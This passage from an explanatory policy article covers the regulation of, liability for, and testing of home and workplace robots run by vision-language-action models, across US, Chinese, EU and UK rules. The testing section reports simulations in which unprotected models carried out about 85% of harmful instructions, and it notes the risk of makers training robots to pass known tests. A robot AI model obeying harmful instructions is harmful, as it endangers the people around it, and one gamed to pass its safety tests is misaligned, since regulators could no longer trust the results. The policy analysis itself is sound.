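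The United States has no federal approval process for workplace robots and no workplace safety standard specifically for them. Employers must guard dangerous machines, lock off the power during maintenance and remove "recognized hazards" that could cause death or serious harm. The phrase "recognized hazards" covers a robot arm that could crush someone more clearly than a new kind of mistake by a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which people may not recognise as a hazard until it injures someone.

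In February 2026 a committee under China's industry ministry published a standards system for humanoids and embodied AI, covering areas from computing and limbs to safety and ethics. It is a plan for which standards to write and does not license robots. By itself, it would not have required a barrier at the shows where humanoids kicked children.

### Who pays for the harm

People injured by a robotaxi know whom to sue, because one company usually builds the driving system and runs the service. But if a home robot injures someone, its maker, the supplier of its AI model, a remote operator and the owner who gave the instruction could all blame one another.

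In many American states, someone injured by a badly designed product has to show that a safer design was feasible. A claimant can't identify a faulty line in a neural network, so they may do better to argue that the robot lacked a force limit or a safety filter. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume one once the claimant shows that it is likely. Britain's rule for self-driving cars is simpler. The insurer pays the victim first, then recovers the money from whoever was responsible.

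Liability also gives makers a reason to prevent injuries. If a serious injury costs $1 million, and a robot causes one every 1,000 years of use, the expected cost is $1,000 a year per robot, or 5% of the price of 1X's NEO. At one injury every 10,000 years, the expected cost falls to $100 a year. But insurers can't set accurate premiums until they know the injury rate, and if a maker goes bankrupt, the people its robots injured won't be paid unless the law required the maker to carry insurance.

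### The gap in the home

An American company can sell a home humanoid without showing it to any regulator. If the company learns of a defect that could seriously hurt people, it has to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours, and the commission can seek a recall. Products made mainly for children of 12 or younger need tests by an outside laboratory, so a toy robot for a six-year-old has to pass tests that a 30 kg home humanoid does not.

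The EU gap is narrower. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances covered by electrical safety law, and a maker might argue that a robot that irons shirts is one of them. Makers generally certify such appliances themselves.

Governments could require an independent laboratory to test home robots before sale. The laboratory might push a robot over beside a crash-test dummy, cut its internet connection while it carries a pan, and give it dangerous instructions in innocent-sounding words. Even a short test would stop the worst products. In simulations by Wen and colleagues, unprotected vision-language-action models carried out about 85% of harmful instructions. A robot that complied at that rate would have less than a 1% chance of refusing three in a row.

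Testing would miss rare errors. A robot that passes 10,000 trials without a mistake could still have a failure rate of three in 10,000. If robots with that failure rate were in 100,000 homes and each faced a comparable danger once a week, they could fail up to about 1,560 times a year.

Makers can also object that no laboratory can test every chore a general-purpose robot might attempt, that each update would need a new test, and that the fees would favour large companies. The first objection is the strongest, but a regulator could approve a robot for one named chore at a time, much as a robotaxi has an operational design domain. For updates, the laboratory could repeat a smaller set of tests, keeping some secret so that companies can't train their robots for them.

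Staged permits, like California's for self-driving cars, would suit home robots better than a single test. A maker could start with a few hundred homes and add more only after reporting every injury, the hours its robots spent within reach of people, and how much of that time a remote operator controlled them.
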